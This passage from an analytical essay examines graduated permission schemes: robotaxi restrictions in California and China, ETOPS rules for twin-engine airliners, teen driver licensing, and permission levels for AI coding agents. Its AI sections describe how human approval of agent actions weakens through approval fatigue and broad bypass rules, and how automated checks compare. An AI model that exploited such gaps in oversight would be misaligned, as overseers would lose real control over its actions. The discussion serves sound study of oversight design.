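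On this evidence, the freeway ban was probably not an overcorrection. Two rounds of repair had failed to fix a known fault, and the people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in the cars. City rides, which are most of the business, continued at more than half a million a week nationwide.

The case that Waymo under-reacted in April is stronger. It lifted its first restriction within weeks, and seven of its cars then drove into live roadworks in one day. A trial on closed lanes with safety drivers might have revealed the fault with the cones, though that test is easier to think of in hindsight.

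The ban was still in force in the most recent reports, from 18 and 19 November. Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timeline. Unlike with the stops in April and May, Waymo's own committee cannot decide by itself to end this one in California.

### China's freeze on new permits

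On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stalled in Wuhan. China then froze new permits nationwide and had begun issuing them again by August.

A freeze like this affects every company waiting for a permit, including those whose cars had not stalled, but does not by itself take cars that already have permits off the road. US regulators did something similar when they capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX, but that cap applied only to the manufacturer at fault.

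Freezing everyone's permits makes sense if the regulator suspects that other fleets share the weakness. A hundred cars stalling together is more like one failure than a hundred separate ones, and it could happen to any fleet that depends on common software or a common control centre. Officials could use the delay to find out how each company would clear stalled cars from the road, and the freeze was useful if companies had to prove they could do this before permits resumed. If officials merely waited for the publicity to fade, nobody learned anything and careful companies were delayed along with careless ones.

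California had its own mass stall in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo updated the software. The California State Assembly's paper records no action against Waymo's permit. Under the old rules, the DMV could not issue any order short of suspending Waymo's service, and doing nothing was probably better than that. With its present powers, the DMV could have required Waymo to run fewer cars downtown until the update was ready.

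### What can so few cases show?

| California case | What went wrong | What the DMV could order | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Test car hit a divider and sign | Suspension or revocation | Driverless testing |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Blocked crews and a collision with a fire engine | Suspension or revocation | Half the fleet, by agreement |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian, and a dispute over disclosure | Suspension or revocation | All driverless cars in the state |
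| Waymo, May 2026 | Seven cars entered roadworks | Restriction as well | Freeway rides, apparently by Waymo's choice |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Three more did so, and one tried to pass police | Restriction as well | Driverless freeway driving |

The new rules may not explain why Waymo lost only freeway access while Cruise collapsed, because the two cases differed in other ways. Cruise's case involved a gravely injured pedestrian and a dispute over what the company had told officials, and Waymo's involved neither. Cruise was also already shrinking its fleet after months of complaints, while Waymo had a record of 270 million miles.

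The DMV would probably have suspended Cruise even with the new powers. Cruise's cars could have dragged somebody on any street, so limiting where or when they drove would not have removed the danger, and the DMV could not rely on the company's reports to judge whether a repair had worked. The new powers would more likely have changed the DMV's response in August 2023, because they would have let it choose a restriction suited to the fault.

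Companies also accepted restrictions before anyone could impose them. Cruise did so in 2023. Waymo limited its own freeway driving in April 2026, days before the new rules took effect, and again in May, three weeks after. If the DMV had merely asked for restrictions in November, Waymo might well have agreed.

Such agreements depend partly on the threat of suspension, which weakens as a company grows. By late 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Suspending the whole service over a fault in how its cars handle freeway roadworks would be hard to defend. The DMV can credibly threaten a freeway ban, so the new powers may matter most for the largest operators.

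The power to restrict could also lead regulators to make more mistakes in both directions. A regulator that finds restriction easy may impose it on weak evidence, or when the danger calls for a full suspension. The DMV acted against two companies in eight years under the old rules and restricted a third within seven months of the new ones. That increase doesn't show that the DMV became harsher, because Waymo's cars were driving far more than any robotaxi fleet had in 2018.

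More cases would help only if the DMV recorded the right data. Its new reports cover crashes, stalled cars, system failures and total miles. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything may not fit any of the event categories, although the DMV can ask about it and police can issue a notice. The draft rules would also require each car's total miles, but not separate figures for freeways and city streets. The DMV will need to know the number of incursions and the freeway miles driven to judge whether Waymo's next repair works.

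## Do permissions granted in steps produce steadier trust and learning?

California's robotaxi permits are an example of *graduated permission*, in which a system can gain or lose freedom based on stated evidence. Young drivers and twin-engine airliners have operated under such schemes for decades, and people who use AI agents have begun to improvise their own.

### The parts of a graduated scheme

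A graduated scheme needs levels of freedom, evidence for moving up, triggers for moving down and a rule for regaining a lost level. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and its managers write these rules before the agent starts work:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds for staff to send | 300 refunds with no serious error | None (lowest level) |
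| 2 | Send refunds of up to $50 | 3,000 refunds with no serious error | Two serious errors in the last 1,000 refunds |
| 3 | Send refunds of up to $500 | None (highest level) | Two serious errors in the last 1,000 refunds |

A single error restarts the count toward promotion but does not lower the agent's level. An agent that averages one serious error per 10,000 refunds has only about a 0.5% chance of making at least two in a given 1,000, while an agent that averages one per 100 is almost certain to. Demoting an agent after two serious errors in 1,000 refunds therefore removes bad agents quickly and rarely penalizes a good one for bad luck. An error of a kind nobody had foreseen would still justify an immediate pause.

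To regain a level of permission, managers must find the cause, fix it and collect the evidence again. Washington's subway had no such rule after its 2009 collision, and a suspension meant to be temporary lasted 15 years. OpenAI came closer to this approach in 2026, when it reviewed its halted research workloads one at a time.

Moving a system down one permission level is a smaller correction than withdrawing it, so it is less likely to overshoot, but it may be too little for a serious danger. A scheme can allow for this by moving the system straight to the lowest level after a severe error.

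### What a clean record can prove

The managers chose 300 and 3,000 refunds using the *rule of three*, a shortcut for records that contain no failures. If each refund has a chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of *n* refunds without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 refunds and 0.1% after 3,000. The managers raise the limit from $50 to $500 only after ten times as many refunds without a failure. If no error can cost more than the refund itself, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per refund on both of the upper levels (1% of $50, or 0.1% of $500).

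By the same rule, a company that completes 50,000 test miles in California without a crash has shown only that its cars probably crash fewer than 60 times per million miles. The California DMV requires ten times as many miles for heavy trucks, which lowers the bound to six per million if those miles are also crash-free.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. On US roads there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so bounding a fleet's death rate at the human level takes

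3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a single death. Many safe fleets would fail even this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would expect 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of none. It would need to drive further to show that it was safer than human drivers.

| How often a fault causes a failure | Chance that it does so within 50,000 test miles |
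|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 99% |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 39% |
| Once in a million miles | 5% |
| Once in 100 million miles | 0.05% |

Steps of this size can screen for common faults but not for rare disasters. A test fleet would almost never encounter the situation that led to Cruise's 2023 crash by chance. Engineers can stage such situations on a closed track, and regulators can limit the damage a system could do. Regulators can also count a more frequent event that tends to come before a disaster. Aviation regulators used this method to decide how far a twin-engine airliner could fly from land.

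### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

US airlines have long had to keep twin-engine planes within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, in case an engine fails. The rule suited the piston era. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, reports that in 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, with a double failure about once every 8 million. At that rate, a fleet of 200 planes could expect one double failure every 16 years.

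Jet engines were far more reliable, and regulators began to make exceptions under a programme known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The first ones, in 1977, allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the later steps:

| Longest flying time from an airport | Introduced | Highest rate of engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needed first |
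|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | A year with that plane and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 2000 | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes |

For other flights beyond 180 minutes, the 2007 rule set a limit of 0.01.

Each combination of plane and engine normally also needed 250,000 engine-hours of experience. That much flying would produce about 12 shutdowns at the 120-minute limit and five at the 180-minute limit, enough to roughly estimate the shutdown rate. Waiting for double failures would have taken far longer and might have killed people.

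A simplified calculation shows how the number of shutdowns relates to the disaster. If each engine shuts down *r* times per hour and the longest diversion takes *T* hours, then the chance of losing both engines, per hour of flight, is about

2r × rT.

In a double failure, either engine can fail first, and the other must then fail before the plane lands. This works out to one double failure per 100 million flight hours with the 120-minute figures and about one per 400 million with the 180-minute figures. The second rate is lower because the stricter shutdown limit more than offsets the longer diversion.

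The formula works only if the engines fail independently, but a shared cause can stop both. In 2001 a twin-engine airliner landed in the eastern Atlantic without power because its crew had not realised that it was leaking fuel. Counting ordinary engine shutdowns would not have revealed this danger. The FAA considered everyone on board extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule required a low-fuel warning in new designs.

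### Did the steps keep trust steady?

ETOPS had problems early on. According to DeSantis, Boeing recorded 25 events, including 21 flights that turned back or diverted, in about 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986. Six of the events happened more than an hour from an airport. In January 1988, three Boeing 767s diverted within four days, two of them on ETOPS flights.

The FAA continued the programme, and a month after those diversions its head told staff to speed up work on a 180-minute limit, which manufacturers wanted in order to sell more planes. MIT researchers had meanwhile criticised the agency's methods in a report the FAA had commissioned. They pointed out that a strong headwind could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, while equipment for putting out cargo fires might last only a few minutes beyond the 120. They also found it odd that airlines did not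 have to practise a long diversion on one engine before carrying passengers. The FAA resisted releasing the report for a year.

The results were nevertheless good. By 2004, airlines were making more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, compared with fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and engine shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 per 1,000 hours or lower. In 2003 a United Airlines Boeing 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing safely in Hawaii. DeSantis argues that, up to 2013, no ETOPS flight had been lost because of a danger the programme was meant to address. He excludes crashes caused by pilot error and those that happened during landing.

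The record fits the idea that granting permission in steps keeps trust steady. The FAA widened permission over three decades, and a few early diversions did not lead to a general withdrawal. But nobody can compare this record with a world in which regulators allowed 180 minutes at once, or never. Airlines also had their own reasons to improve their engines. Airline staff at a 1991 seminar put the average cost of one shutdown at $850,000, more than an industry estimate of the yearly profit from a plane. Engines on larger aircraft improved as well, perhaps because ETOPS spread better practices or because engine technology was advancing anyway.

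ETOPS also could not ensure the reliability of parts that had not been tested under it. Boeing designed the 787 for ETOPS from the beginning, but regulators grounded it in 2013 after two serious battery failures. DeSantis concludes that regulators should apply ETOPS principles to new technology such as lithium-ion batteries.

### Young drivers and the rise at 18

US states began introducing graduated driver licensing in 1996, according to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*. Teenagers first drive under supervision. They may then drive alone, usually with limits on night driving, carrying several young passengers, or both, before they get a full licence.

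Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) studied fatal crashes in every state from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when a state had both limits with periods when a state had none of the scheme's main elements. The State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011) reprints their main results:

| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change with stronger schemes | 95% range |
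|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16–19 combined | not given | −3% | −8% to +3% |

At average crash rates, these changes mean about seven fewer drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 16-year-olds, but five or six more per 100,000 18-year-olds. The study found no clear gain for teenagers as a whole.

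Studies that exclude drivers older than 17 cannot detect this. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that the strongest laws were associated with 30% lower fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds, similar to the result for 16-year-olds. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies of graduated licensing and found 19% fewer road accidents, but rated the evidence low-quality.

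Delayed learning is one explanation for the rise at 18. *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), a release from the journal's publisher, notes that teenagers now start driving alone at least six months later, which leaves them less time to learn from driving alone before they turn 18. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* supports part of this account, attributing the success of graduated licensing largely to later licences and less risky driving rather than to any direct improvement in skill.

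But most state schemes apply only to people under 18, so some teenagers may wait until they can skip the steps. If so, the extra crashes at 18 would come from new drivers who had never gone through the scheme. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this from Ohio. The state requires applicants under 18, but not older ones, to hold a learner's permit for at least six months, practise for 50 hours and take lessons with a driving school.

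In their first year, drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000, compared with 158 for those licensed at 17 and 180 for those licensed at 18. The gap between 16 and 18 was still 19% after the researchers adjusted for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and test results. But the law also required professional lessons, so the steps may not explain the whole difference. Drivers licensed at 21 to 24, who were also exempt from the scheme, crashed about as often as those licensed at 16, so age or the reasons for waiting may matter as much as the scheme.

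If the restrictions delay learning, states should relax them sooner or add practice that teaches more. If teenagers are instead avoiding the scheme, states should extend it to older beginners. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could group the crashes of 18-year-old drivers by when each driver was first licensed.

Giving an AI agent more freedom is risky, even in steps. Crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months after a driver gets a licence, even with graduated licensing, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*. Whoever gives an agent more freedom should therefore check its work most closely just after the change.

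### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
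| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and removes obstacles, such as a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only shut the agent down |

They treat the level of autonomy as a choice for developers, separate from how capable the agent is and from its *agency*, which depends on the tools it can use. An agent that only has a calculator can safely run all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. The shop could therefore keep its agent at one level of autonomy and still limit the damage by capping refunds.

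Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit an agent with evidence of its maximum autonomy level, and the body would run its own tests before certifying that level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels to classify agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

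The levels describe how much freedom an agent has, but not how much evidence should earn it. To measure an agent's autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding more human help in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how often it does something dangerous. OSWorld, one of the test sets they mention, has 369 tasks. If an agent completed them all without a dangerous action, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous actions would still be about 0.8% per task, so it could take about eight dangerous actions a day while doing 1,000 similar tasks.

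### How users widen an agent's freedom

Most users widen an agent's permissions without a written scheme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

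Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they actively monitor the agent instead of approving each action. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not, which may be one reason this approach could work.

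This would be a healthy pattern, but the data also fit less favorable explanations. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions could rise with automatic approval even if users were no more attentive than before. The sample also covers only people who signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and less satisfied users would have left long before reaching that total.

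The average can rise gradually even if each user switches suddenly from approving everything to approving nothing, as long as users switch at different times. To distinguish steps from sudden jumps, researchers would need to follow each user's settings over time.

In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which included writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws. A graduated scheme would usually involve closer supervision of harder tasks, although checking every step of a long task is often impractical.

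### When approval becomes routine

The lower levels of a permission scheme protect nobody if people approve every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the company tested what happened when one was harmful.

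Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

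Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and testers working in somebody else's code have less reason to be careful than developers working in their own. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large difference. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers.

The experiment compared human approval with an automated check. No group of testers earned wider permissions as they went, so it did not test whether granting permissions in steps differs from granting them all at once. To test that, researchers could give some new users full automatic approval from the start and have others earn it, then count the errors each group missed and the users in each who gave up after a failure.

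A better-designed scheme can still ask for human approval where people pay attention. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of actions by other companies' agents appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only for those actions, its user would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read. The agent or its software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and Feng and colleagues warn that identifying consequential actions may be difficult.

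Under Claude Code's new default, the agent's permissions step down if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent goes back to asking the user. The user then has to catch dangerous commands, and similar reviewers missed 86% of them in the experiment. But someone who has just learned of several blocked actions may look more carefully than someone facing a fiftieth routine request. The experiment did not test this.

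### Passing the test without becoming safer

Operators will try to meet whatever criterion earns them more freedom. A robotaxi company could collect its test miles on quiet roads, and the shop's staff could give the agent only simple refunds until it reached level 3. The rule of three would then bound the failure rate only for easy work, not for the harder work that follows.

Airlines and manufacturers argued over the criterion. When the FAA proposed its 2007 rule, many commenters wanted fewer events to count as engine shutdowns, or milder consequences for a high shutdown rate. The final definition includes cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again. It excludes an engine that restarts automatically, and one that keeps running but doesn't produce the thrust the crew wants. The last exclusion follows long practice, although a very weak engine may be little better than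 a stopped one when the plane is over an ocean.

Trying to improve a score does no harm if removing the danger is the easiest way to improve it. An airline that fixes its oil leaks, for example, will have fewer engine shutdowns and safer flights. Miles driven are a worse criterion because a company can add them without fixing anything. A regulator can make it harder to raise a score without improving safety by choosing the test conditions itself, defining what counts before the counting starts, and checking a random sample of the operator's records.

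### Evidence from an older version

A new model may behave differently from the one that earned the permission. Feng and colleagues propose that a change to an agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings can invalidate its certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, with a faster review for minor updates.

Strict renewal could stop agents from ever moving up. If the shop's agent handles 100 refunds a day, it needs a month to complete the 3,000 refunds required for level 3. A supplier that replaced the model every three weeks would keep the agent at level 2 forever, however good each version was.

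The managers could instead give old evidence partial credit. If they counted each of the old version's 3,000 clean refunds as a tenth, the new version would start with the equivalent of 300 clean refunds, which gives a bound of 1%. It would begin at level 2, one level below the old version. The size of the discount is a judgement, but it should be larger after a change of model than after a small change of wording. The managers could also run the old refunds through the new version in a test environment before it handles real money, though this would cover only situations that had already come up.

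For the Boeing 777, the FAA created another substitute for experience, a process called "early ETOPS" that let a new plane qualify before it had flown any passengers. The manufacturer had to show that it had removed the design flaws of earlier planes, pass demanding tests on the ground and in the air, and keep reporting and fixing problems after the plane entered service. AI developers can repeat tests far more cheaply than Boeing can, but they know less about why their systems fail, so they would find it harder to make a similar argument from design.

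### Why permissions rise more easily than they fall

An operator who wants more freedom will prepare the evidence and ask for it, but nobody has the same incentive to ask for less. A user who has stopped seeing permission requests may also forget that the setting exists. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions altogether or told the agent not to ask again before running system commands. Almost half had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

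The simplest remedy is an expiry date. If a permission lapses after, say, six months unless the operator provides fresh evidence, doing nothing lowers the permission level instead of preserving it. The drawback is more paperwork for systems that work well, and renewals could become routine.

Automatic triggers are another remedy, but they can be unfair to small operators. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day. Its engines run 73,000 hours a year, so one engine shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, and keeps it there for a year. An airline with 100 such planes could have seven shutdowns and stay within the limit.

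If both airlines' engines really failed at half the permitted rate, the small airline would still have a 31% chance of exceeding the limit in a given year, compared with about 3% for the large one. A rule that cut permission automatically would punish many careful small airlines for bad luck.

The FAA therefore does not withdraw an airline's ETOPS approval for a high shutdown rate alone. The airline must investigate every shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. If more follow, and the FAA finds a common cause or a fault in the airline's whole programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem. This protects small airlines from being penalised for bad luck, but it lets the regulator decide when to act, and pressure from industry could lead it to wait too long. A fixed deadline for the investigation, with an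 automatic move down one level if the airline missed it, would reduce that risk without treating every unlucky year as a failure.
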